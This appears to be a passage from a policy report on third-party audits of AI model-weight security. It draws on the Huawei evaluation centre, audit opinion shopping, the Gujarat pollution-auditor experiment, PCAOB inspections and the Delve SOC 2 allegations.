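Two years later the results were mixed. Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020. An outdated operating system, which had worried the board since 2018, still needed replacing on about a quarter of the affected circuit boards. The centre's work showed no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020. By then the government had told telecoms companies to stop buying certain Huawei products, mainly because new American sanctions would make the equipment harder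 to assess, rather than because of the board's findings.

The system was also slow to warn the public. GCHQ first demanded better control over Huawei's software versions in 2010. The centre described many of the problems in a 2016 report to the NCSC, and Huawei rejected the findings. That same year, the board told readers of its annual report that the risks were under control.

### What might explain the different results

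| | Payment cards | Facebook under the 2012 order | Huawei in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The systems that handle card data, normally once a year | Staff, documents and controls, every two years | Source code and equipment, all year round |
| Criteria | A common industry standard | Largely the company's own | Good engineering practice, as government specialists saw it |
| Payment | The company pays the assessor | The company paid the assessor | Huawei paid for the centre, and the government paid for the audit of its independence |
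| Bad news | The company shares the attestation, though Visa can remove a service provider from its list | The public saw the opinion only after a freedom of information request | A board with a government chair reported every year |
| Consequences | Heartland paid up to $60 million, and Trustwave remained the market leader | A $5 billion settlement, a stricter order and a new assessor | Huawei fixed specific faults, but its engineering improved little |

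Access probably explains a good part of the difference. Full-time specialists with source code can find mistakes that an assessor on a short visit will miss. The freedom to publish may matter just as much, because the centre's 2016 findings did not help the public until the board reported similar problems two years later. GCHQ chaired the board and did not depend on Huawei for its income, although Huawei's representatives on the board also agreed to the report's text.

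Huawei paid for its assessment and still received a damning public report. Payment could still bias other assessments, because GCHQ's control over appointments and the final decision may have offset its effect in Huawei's case. Experiments on who pays the auditor are better evidence on that question. The payment card cases suggest that outside criteria are not enough to make an assessment reliable, because Heartland and Target had both passed assessments against a standard they had not written.

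Politics could explain the British result equally well. Parliament had criticised the arrangement, and the United States was pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of their networks, so British officials had good reason to look strict. A government might be much less willing to publish bad news about one of its own leading AI companies. Huawei's engineering may also have been worse than that of most companies, so a less independent assessor might have criticised it too.

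The three cases differ in at least five ways, so they cannot show which difference mattered. Heartland, Target and Facebook are also famous because something went wrong after a favourable assessment, whereas an assessor who quietly persuades a company to fix a vulnerability gets little publicity. The Huawei centre is known for its critical reports, but there is no comparable public test of whether those reports kept intruders out of British networks.

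Comparing Facebook's assessments with one another avoids some of these problems because the company stays the same. PwC became more critical between 2017 and 2019 under an unchanged order, so the stricter rules of 2020 cannot fully explain why Protiviti was also critical. Public attention after Cambridge Analytica could account for both results, and a frontier developer with no known theft would not face that kind of pressure.

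## Can a developer shop for a favourable opinion?

A developer that expects a bad opinion on the security of its weights can look for a way to get a better one without fixing the problem, which accountants call opinion shopping. The term usually refers to changing auditors, but a developer that commissions its own audit has other ways to get a better opinion.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example hears from its auditor in May that engineers on the research cluster have been approving their own copy requests. The auditor expects to give an adverse opinion in July. The developer then has several options:

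- It can replace the auditor with one who thinks the block on copies to outside machines makes up for the missing approvals.
- It can threaten to do so. The head of security mentions that the contract is up for renewal and that a competitor has quoted a lower fee. If the auditor gives way, outsiders see the same auditor and the same clean opinion as last year.
- Before it hires a replacement, it can sound out several auditors by asking how each would treat self-approved requests. Any sensible buyer asks candidates how they work, so outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary tender.
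- It can narrow the scope to the customer servers, where the approval rule worked.
- It can choose easier criteria. An auditor who would fault it under "a second employee approves every copy" might clear it under "the company has a process for approving copies".
- It can stop the audit in June, before there is an opinion. The confidentiality agreement then keeps the auditor quiet.

A developer can get a favourable opinion even from a strict and honest auditor by narrowing the audit's scope or easing its criteria. A careful reader can notice either tactic if the public letter states the scope and criteria, but outsiders have no way to notice an audit that stopped early. Something similar is already possible in AI, since developers in METR's pilot in early 2026 could withdraw without public notice.

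### What extra attempts do to the odds

In the invented example of 1,000 developers, 30% have inadequate security. The auditor catches 70% of those and wrongly faults 5% of the others, so a developer with a clean opinion has an 11.9% chance of inadequate security. In a second version of the example, every developer tries up to three auditors, stops at the first clean opinion and keeps any adverse ones private. This version assumes that the auditors are equally good, that their mistakes are independent, and that no developer changes anything between attempts.

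The first auditor clears 90 of the 300 developers with inadequate security. The other 210 try again, and 63 succeed. Of the remaining 147, about 44 get a clean opinion on the third attempt. In total, 197 of the 300 have a clean letter to publish, more than twice the 90 cleared on the first attempt. Almost all of the 700 developers with adequate security have one too, because the chance of three wrong adverse opinions in a row is 1 in 8,000. So about 897 developers publish a clean opinion, and 197 of them, or 22.0%, have inadequate security.

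The formula is the same as for a single audit, except that a developer now fails to get a clean opinion only if all three auditors fault it:

p(1 − d³) / [p(1 − d³) + (1 − p)(1 − f³)] = (0.3 × 0.657) / (0.3 × 0.657 + 0.7 × 0.9999) ≈ 22.0%

The result changes a lot if the public knows about the earlier attempts. About 44 inadequate developers get two adverse opinions and then a clean one (300 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1). Fewer than two adequate developers have the same history (700 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.66). A developer with this history has a 96.4% chance of having inadequate security (44.1/45.76).

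| What the reader knows about the clean opinion | Chance that security is inadequate |
|---|---|
| The developer tried one auditor | 11.9% |
| The developer could try three and hide adverse opinions | 22.0% |
| One adverse opinion came first | 65.5% |
| Two adverse opinions came first | 96.4% |

The public letter could be identical in all four cases. A reader who knew about even one earlier adverse opinion would be more worried after the clean opinion than before any audit. That worry would be unfair to a developer that had fixed its research cluster between the second and third audits, so the reader also needs to know what changed.

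Real auditors are not independent. They learn similar methods, work from the same criteria, and may all forget to look for copies made outside the approval process. If three auditors always reached the same verdict, trying again would never help, and the chance would stay at 11.9%. If they always agreed on half of the developers and judged the other half independently, it would be 17.4%. Shared mistakes also make adverse opinions less informative. If the second auditor repeated the first one's judgement, two adverse opinions would be no more informative than one, and the 96.4% would fall to 65.5%.

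But the developer doesn't have to choose auditors at random. If it knows of a lenient auditor who catches only 40% of inadequate developers, it can go there first. After a clean opinion from that auditor, the chance that the developer's security is inadequate is 21.3%, almost the same as after three attempts with better auditors, and there is no adverse opinion to discover.

In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled a similar problem in credit ratings. The seller of an asset can get several ratings and publish only the best one, so published ratings come out too favourable even if every agency is right on average. Sellers gain little from shopping when assets are simple, because agencies mostly agree, but they gain more when assets are complex and agencies disagree. In the model, more competition among agencies makes the problem worse. Weight security is probably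 closer to the complex case, because experts disagree so much about the most capable attackers. A developer might therefore gain most by shopping for an opinion on its defences against those attackers, which is the question that matters most to governments.

### Why it is hard to catch companies shopping

Researchers can see the opinion a company got from its new auditor, but not the one its old auditor would have given.

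Early American studies compared companies' audit opinions before and after a change of auditor. Most found that companies that switched after a bad opinion were no more likely to get a good one, and some researchers concluded that shopping was futile. This comparison can mislead if the companies that switch are in worse shape than those that don't. Suppose 100 companies dismiss their auditors after a bad opinion, and 20 of them get a clean one the next year. Another 100 companies with bad opinions keep their auditors, and 25 of them get a clean one. If only 10 of the companies that switched would have got a clean opinion from their old auditors, switching doubled their chances, even though they did worse than the companies that stayed.

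Comparing only companies that switched auditors also misses those that keep a lenient auditor because a new one might be stricter. Michael Wilkins, an accounting professor, told the American Accounting Association that opinion shopping "can also drive a decision not to switch".

*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) deals with both problems using British data. Lennox built a statistical model to predict a company's audit opinion from its characteristics and whether it changed auditors. He used the model to estimate each company's chance of a bad opinion if it switched and if it stayed, then checked whether companies tended to make the choice with the lower chance. For example, a shopper would switch if it had a 12% chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor and a 7% chance from a new one, and stay if the figures were reversed.

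Lennox found that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about whether to change auditors. The evidence of shopping disappeared when Lennox left out the companies that kept their auditors, so the early American studies may well have missed it.

### Evidence from American companies

American companies had to disclose auditor changes promptly, while British ones did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. This could have made shopping rarer in the US. Lennox (2002) tested this in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* by applying the same method to American companies from 1996 to 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals.

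Dismissals that looked like opinion shopping also came later in the reporting period than others. A company that waits can predict its auditor's opinion better, has more time to find a compliant replacement, and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems. Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals, and independent directors were more likely to leave the committees that disapproved. Lennox could not tell whether managers had pushed the directors out or the directors had resigned in protest.

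The closest financial equivalent of a weight security audit is the audit of internal controls that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires of larger American companies. The auditor has to give an adverse opinion if the company has even one "material weakness" at the end of the year, but reports a less serious "significant deficiency" only to management and the audit committee. Telling the two apart is often a matter of judgement, so a company might reasonably hope that another auditor would classify the same problem as less serious.

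*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) used Lennox's method to examine 11,361 yearly observations, from 2005 to 2011, of companies that started the year with one of the four largest accounting firms as their auditor. In 322 of these observations, the company dismissed its auditor. The study concluded that companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls. For the average company, switching would have raised the predicted chance of an adverse opinion by 2.5 percentage points, so keeping the same auditor was often the better way to get a clean one.

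The timing of dismissals supports this explanation. The researchers tested for shopping separately among dismissals in the first half of the year and the 85 in the second half. They found evidence of it in all 18 versions of the test for late dismissals and in 6 of 18 for early ones. Of the companies that switched late, 54% moved to a firm outside the four largest, compared with 33% of those that switched early. They also found signs of shopping among 1,124 observations where a company's accounts contained misstatements but it had reported no material weakness.

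This evidence is also limited, because the researchers inferred shopping from a statistical model and never saw a company discuss it. A new auditor might have good reasons to find fewer faults, such as a better understanding of the business. Evidence of shopping was weaker among companies that moved between the four largest audit firms. An earlier study that Newton and colleagues discuss found that companies with adverse opinions on their controls tended to choose better auditors when they switched, perhaps to show that they were improving.

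Threats of dismissal are even harder to study because when a threat works, the auditor is not dismissed. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* suggests that auditors might be reluctant to give more adverse opinions on internal controls because these may increase their chances of dismissal. Research summarized by the American Accounting Association found more shopping for opinions on controls when investors were optimistic. If the same is true of security audits, frontier developers may be most tempted to shop during an investment boom.

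A company can also keep its accounting firm but change the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that companies in Spain shopped successfully by changing firms, but none that they did so by changing partners. It contrasts this with a 2016 study by Chen and colleagues, which did find evidence of successful shopping among partners in China. Whether changing partners works probably depends on how much freedom partners have within their firms. If a public letter on weight security named the person who led the audit as well as the firm, readers could more easily check for this kind of shopping.

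### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that the terms on which auditors are hired change what they report comes from a two-year experiment at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

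Since 1996, the most polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

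The researchers randomly put about half the plants under new rules with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
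4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some of the other plants, which were still under the old rules. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have made up results that would show compliance without attracting attention.

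Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the new rules, the gap shrank to about 5 points. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at those that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

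Plants also polluted less under the new rules. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest improvement that came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. In practice the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. Plants only slightly above it therefore had little reason to clean up, and the share of readings within the limit didn't rise significantly. For a frontier developer, an honest adverse opinion might likewise change little unless a customer, insurer or regulator acted on it.

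Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but no randomized comparison tested the bonuses alone. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central fund pays but plants choose their auditors, a lenient auditor still gets more work. If a third party assigns auditors at random without fixing the price, the fee may still be too low for a proper audit. Without repeat measurements, a plant can pay its auditor on the side. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

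The approach would suit some parts of a weight security audit better than others. A second team could draw another forty copy requests from the same log and see whether it found a similar number of missing approvals. But no instrument measures whether an intelligence service could steal the weights, so there would be nothing to base an accuracy bonus on. Every repeat check would also give more people access to the developer's secrets. (Who should check the auditors is a large question of its own.)

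### What each remedy would stop

The main remedies affect different kinds of shopping.

| Way of shopping | Public notice of auditor changes | Public register of started audits | Fixed term | Outside body assigns the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the auditor | Visible | Visible | Blocked until the term ends | Blocked |
| Threatening to replace the auditor | Costlier to carry out | Costlier to carry out | Empty until the term ends | Empty |
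| Sounding out several auditors | Visible only if the rules cover consultations | Not visible | Possible between terms | Pointless |
| Narrowing the scope | Not visible | Visible if the entry states the scope | Still possible | Still possible unless the body sets the scope |
| Choosing easier criteria | Not visible | Visible if the entry states the criteria | Still possible | Still possible unless the body sets the criteria |
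| Stopping an audit early | Visible if the auditor leaves | Visible | Harder | Harder |

Listed American companies already have to publicly disclose a change of auditor, under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. They must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether its recent opinions had reservations, and whether the two sides disagreed. The departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The company must also disclose certain earlier consultations with the new auditor about the opinion it might give, which discourages companies from sounding out auditors before hiring them. The company does not have to give a general reason for the change.

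Disclosure hasn't stopped shopping, since both American studies found it while companies were required to report auditor changes. It does make shopping more expensive, as Lennox cites evidence that share prices fell when a notice revealed a disagreement. When the audit covers the security of model weights, a detailed explanation could also help a thief, because mentioning a disagreement about the backup site would show where to look. The notice could instead use broad categories, such as a disagreement over scope, access or the conclusion, and the departing auditor could confirm which one applied.

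A register of started audits would give readers much of the information in the table of probabilities above. Medical researchers similarly register trials before they begin, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones with disappointing results. On signing the contract, the auditor would enter the scope, criteria and expected finishing date, and would later record the result or who had stopped the audit. If the developer made the entries, it could leave out an audit it expected to fail.

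A register might, however, discourage developers from asking for help. A company with weak security ought to be able to hire an expert to find its problems without announcing it. But if the register exempts that kind of advice, a developer could hire a consultant to run a full rehearsal and start the official audit only when it expected to pass. That may be acceptable if the rehearsal leads the developer to fix its problems. If the developer used it only to find a lenient auditor, the register would not show the shopping.

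Fixed terms reduce the threat of dismissal. If a developer had to keep its auditor for five years and could end the contract only for serious misconduct, the auditor could give an adverse opinion in the second year without losing the client. The pressure would return in the fifth year if the term was renewable. However, a fixed term could also leave the developer with an incompetent auditor, and an auditor who spends years with one client may start to adopt its point of view.

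Forcing companies to change auditors regularly does little on its own to prevent opinion shopping. False reports were widespread in Gujarat despite its three-year limit, presumably because the next plant also wanted a lenient auditor. The PCAOB considered compulsory rotation and dropped the idea. According to Newton and colleagues, a former head of the accounting firm Deloitte had warned that rotation would let companies disguise shopping as a change they had to make.

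Pooled fees are not in the table because they would not stop any of these practices by themselves. They would weaken the auditor's incentive to please the client if the client didn't also choose the auditor. Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

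A simpler change is to require payment in advance, as New York's attorney general did in a 2008 agreement with the rating agencies. A security auditor who already has the whole fee loses no money if the developer stops the audit early, though the auditor may still hope to be hired the next year.

### Which remedies work with few auditors?

A developer with only three qualified auditors to choose from might find it harder to shop for a favourable opinion, since Newton and colleagues found the clearest signs of shopping in cities where audit firms competed closely. But the wider evidence on competition is mixed, and *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* reports that some studies link a more concentrated market to higher fees and lower quality.

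Specialist auditors of frontier developers would also have few clients. If an auditor had five clients paying equal fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income, so a developer's threat to leave could put strong pressure on it. The same fee would be a tiny share of a large accounting firm's income, although the firm might still worry about losing the developer's other business.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable opinion, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These rules would make auditors more independent, but they would also worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Many of the people who know how to protect model weights have worked for the companies that hold them, and a two-year waiting period would exclude those who had just left.

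A shortage of qualified auditors would weaken random assignment more than the other safeguards. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. If only three auditors were qualified to assess weight security, and one had advised the developer on its defences while another was part of a rival's business, there would be only one left to assign. An outside body could still appoint that auditor, set its fee and stop the developer from dismissing it. Each new auditor would also need months to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

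Pooled fees can work with few auditors, but they work better with many developers. If six developers paid equally into a fund, each would provide a sixth of the money and could threaten to withdraw it. A legal duty to pay would remove that threat. But if the developers controlled the fund, they might still set the fee as low as the plants in Gujarat did.

A register and public notice need no minimum number of auditors and would be cheap to run for a handful of developers. Fixed terms also work, as long as another auditor is available when the term ends. With three auditors and non-renewable five-year terms, a developer would have used all three after fifteen years, and the rules would have to let it return to the first. That auditor might keep in mind during its first term that the client could come back.

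## Who checks that the auditors do their work?

In Gujarat, engineers exposed false pollution reports by repeating the auditors' measurements. An audit of model weight security is harder to repeat, so someone has to check the auditor's work another way. Accountants and certifiers already have three systems for this. A public board inspects the audits of listed American companies, accounting firms review one another's SOC 2 work, and national bodies accredit the firms that issue ISO certificates. In 2026 an anonymous group alleged that auditors had signed hundreds of nearly identical SOC 2 reports, which none of these systems had brought to public attention.

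### Public inspection of financial audits

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, then read the working papers and question the staff. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion on the day it signed. An audit can fail this check even if the client's accounts were correct.

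The board then publishes a report. For example, the PCAOB (2025) report on an Indian firm has separate parts for unsupported opinions, other breaches of the rules, independence and quality control, followed by the firm's response to the draft. The board's reports refer to clients by labels such as "Issuer A", so a reader can learn that an auditor failed to test a company's revenue properly, but not which company it was.

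Quality-control criticisms, which concern the firm as a whole, such as how it trains and supervises its staff, stay private for longer. The PCAOB has to keep them private for 12 months after the report, and if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, they stay private permanently. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued more than three years earlier, in May 2008. This was the first time it had done so to one of the four largest firms.

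A similar rule would partly suit auditors of model weights. Suppose an inspector finds that an auditor stores its notes about a developer's network on poorly protected laptops. Publishing the finding immediately would attract thieves, while the threat of publishing it later gives the auditor a reason to fix the problem. But a year is a long time to leave such notes exposed, so an inspector of security auditors would need a much shorter deadline for some problems.

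The PCAOB's staff found unsupported opinions in 40% of the audits they inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. The 2025 inspections showed another significant decrease, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Because the inspectors seek out audits that are likely to have problems, the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, far more is known about these auditors' work than about that of SOC 2 auditors.

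The results of first inspections can look especially bad. China refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms there until 2022. Its inspectors then found unsupported opinions in seven of the eight audits they chose at KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm.

Inspections work only if the firm doesn't learn too early which audits will be inspected. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential information with him, including a list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Contacts still at the board leaked later lists. KPMG staff used the lists to review the selected files again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams. People who can inspect audits usually come from audit firms and may want to return to them, so a similar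 risk exists wherever experts are scarce.

The PCAOB depends on politicians. The SEC approves its rules, standards and budget, according to *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* by NASBA, the association of the state boards that license American accountants. In April 2025 CPA Practice Advisor reported on draft House legislation to eliminate the PCAOB. The House passed a version that would have moved the board's work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped it from the final budget law. The board's chair left that July and the SEC has since chosen new leadership, but the inspections have continued.

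### Do inspections improve audits?

It is hard to compare inspected and uninspected audit firms in the US, because every firm that audits listed companies is subject to inspection. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the US instead. Their auditors also had to register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in, so Lamoreaux could compare companies whose auditors the board could inspect with companies whose auditors it could not.

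Auditors open to American inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more material weaknesses in internal controls, than auditors who were not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These differences did not exist before the inspections started, so they are less likely to reflect older differences between the countries. Countries that let American inspectors in might still have tightened their own supervision at the same time. The comparison also counts auditors as open to inspection whether or not inspectors had visited them, so part of the effect may come from auditors expecting an inspection.

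Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) studied audits of internal controls, which are closer to an audit of weight security. In its 2010 inspections, the PCAOB had found that eight large firms lacked enough evidence for 46 of 309 opinions on internal controls, or about 15%. DeFond and Lennox used variation in this rate between firms and over time to test whether a firm's opinions became stricter, relative to other firms', after the PCAOB criticized it more.

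They found that firms gave more adverse opinions on controls and charged higher fees after inspectors found more deficiencies. The firms also gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, and those clients probably deserved them, so inspection seems to have made auditors more accurate, not just harsher with everyone. Both studies infer quality from opinions and accounts, and nobody has run an experiment on inspection like the one in Gujarat.

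### Accounting firms reviewing one another

The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 examinations. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), an AICPA podcast from the Journal of Accountancy, stresses that SOC 2 provides the same level of assurance as a financial audit. But the supervision is weaker because it consists mostly of peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another.

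States generally make peer review a condition of a firm's licence. Delaware requires a review every three years, according to the Delaware Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. The AICPA says the reviewer reads working papers and reports, interviews staff and checks personnel files. If the firm does SOC 1 or SOC 2 work, the review must cover some of it. The result is a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. SOC 2 Auditors, a website that compares such firms, says a fail means every engagement the reviewer examined fell short of professional standards.

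Outsiders can see only some peer reviews. The AICPA's *Public File Search* shows review documents for firms that belong to certain AICPA groups or choose to share them. Even the New York committee that oversees peer review in the state gets only limited information from the body that runs the programme for most New York firms, which cites the AICPA's own standards. The New York State Education Department's *2025 Peer Review Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how committee staff found other sources to keep monitoring firms, and some of the posted data was late or inaccurate. Still, the committee made significantly more referrals for discipline after state rules changed.

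A firm can also sell reports before its first review, which is ordinarily due 18 months after the firm enrols, according to Pearlman in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*. A firm that enrolled in January 2026 could sign several hundred SOC 2 reports before July 2027 and truthfully tell customers that it was enrolled in peer review. Pearlman, who works for a company that sells vendor-risk research, adds that the same people could then start again under a new name. The delay makes sense for an honest new firm, which needs to finish some work before anyone can review it, but customers can easily mistake "enrolled" for "reviewed".

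The penalties are mostly educational. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes an AICPA settlement over audit failings in which an accountant, who neither admitted nor denied the allegations, had to complete 21.5 hours of training and pay an outsider to check two of his employee benefit plan audits for a year. Firms that refuse to cooperate with a reviewer can lose their place in the programme, which can threaten their licence in a state that requires enrolment.

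### Accreditation of certifiers

Firms that issue ISO certificates answer to national accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the US and UKAS in Britain. The accreditation body assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for organisations that certify management systems. It reads the certifier's files, checks that the auditors are competent, and sends assessors to watch some audits at clients' premises. It also checks that the certifier is impartial. For example, a certifier must wait at least two years before certifying a management system that it helped to design. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others.

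Watching an audit in person is an advantage over peer review, where the reviewer mostly reads the paperwork afterwards. But an audit team that knows it is being observed will work more carefully than usual, and the certifier pays for its own accreditation. The assessors' findings normally stay private. Accreditation is also voluntary in most fields, so a firm without it can still sell a document that looks like an ISO certificate.

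ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. AWS, Google and Anthropic had announced their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by January 2025, before there was a finished international standard for judging whether a certifier was competent to issue them. Later audits of the same companies should show whether the new requirements make a difference, but the public will see only whether each company keeps its certificate.

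### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get through SOC 2 and similar audits. It raised $32 million in 2025. This kind of software connects to a company's systems and gathers evidence for the auditor. Most companies that sell it are not accounting firms and can't sign a SOC 2 report, so many refer their customers to firms that can.

In December 2025 several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email claiming that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. According to Sherry's *Inc.* article *The Delve Scandal*, the chief executive assured clients that their reports were still valid. In March 2026 people describing themselves as users at client companies published an analysis of the leaked files. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors'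 tests and conclusions itself, that accounting firms signed them without checking, and that the software offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

The leak contained 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. The same clumsy sentence about cloud architecture appeared in 493 of those reports. That alone proves little, because a company may legitimately use a vendor's template to describe its systems. It is harder to explain why the auditor concluded in all 259 Type 2 reports, always in the same words, that the same four controls could not be tested. One of these controls concerned insurance, but the conclusion was about security incidents. Another concerned announcing changes in key staff, and the auditor had supposedly found that no company had made any such change.

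If 95% of companies make no significant staff change during a three-month audit, the chance that 259 in a row make none is less than 1 in 500,000 (0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017). The pattern fits a copied conclusion much better than 259 separate examinations.

DeepDelver reports three other signs. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems. DeepDelver also compared drafts with final reports from a few companies and found no difference except the auditor's signature. The only client that had replaced the template with its own detailed description, a subsidiary of a listed company, received the same tests and conclusions as the other clients.

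DeepDelver claims that over 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, and describes both as Indian operations with little real presence in the US. It also names Accorian, because one draft with Accorian's cover allegedly carried Accorp's firm number, and reports that Delve later moved its ISO 27001 work mainly to another firm, Glocert. The spreadsheet was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits", so the leaked files are mainly evidence about Accorp and much less about the other firms.

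Delve denies the allegations. In a video on 3 April, its founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. They accused the writers of combining fabricated claims with selective screenshots and data taken out of context. Fabrication could explain a pattern found in all 259 reports, but selective quotation couldn't. Delve has told clients that draft reports and templates are only starting points. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the company dropped audit firms "that don't meet our standards" and offered active customers free re-audits and penetration tests. The chief executive apologised to customers, saying that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". The start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve, though one founder described this as "parting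 ways".

The accusers are anonymous, and Delve suggests that competitors are behind them. Their story does gain some credibility from including details that embarrass them. The main writer admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. The company had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 audit and a penetration test included.

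No court, regulator or professional body appears to have made a public finding on the allegations by late November 2026. The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It promises action against its members if auditors broke professional standards, had not enrolled in peer review or had no licence. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

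### Which safeguards missed it

If the allegations are true, confidentiality helped hide the problem, because each of Delve's customers and their business partners would normally see only one SOC 2 report. A single report can look ordinary, and the copying shows only when someone compares several. Outsiders could make that comparison only because of the leak.

Peer reviewers are allowed to make that comparison but often had no reason to, because a reviewer who opened one SOC 2 file per firm would find tests, results and a conclusion in the right format. It isn't clear whether the firms in the Delve case had ever completed a peer review, and a firm in its first 18 months need not have done so. The state boards that license accountants could have intervened if someone had complained, but a client happy with a quick report has little reason to complain.

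The profession had some warning. In December 2022 peer reviewers received an alert about SOC 2 work, and the Minnesota accountants' society MNCPA (2024) later repeated one of its points, that auditors might rely on information from SOC 2 software without testing whether the software works. In February 2026, more than a month before DeepDelver's post, *Journal of Accountancy*'s *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) quoted Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman on the template problem: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". He wasn't speaking of Delve in particular, and Schellman competes with the cheap firms, but he evidently knew how to spot the problem.

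### The AICPA's response

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to do roughly what O'Brien had described. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer should ask how a firm uses SOC 2 software, whether it could reasonably have finished its work in the time it took, and whether it adapted each examination to the client. If the answers are worrying, the reviewer should compare several reports, often about five, from different partners with one another and with earlier years' reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests would probably lead the reviewer to class the work as "nonconforming", meaning it fails professional standards in an important way. The firm might then have to change its quality system or let outsiders review its finished work.

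Comparing five reports is enough to detect copying if a firm copies all of its reports. If it copies one in five, a random sample of five will include at least two copies only about 26% of the time, and a sample of ten about 62%. A firm could also defeat the comparison by rewording each report with a language model. The hours an auditor works are harder to disguise, and the AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) for May lists hours spent on SOC 2 examinations as a risk factor. If four accountants sign 600 reports a year, each has fewer than two working days per report.

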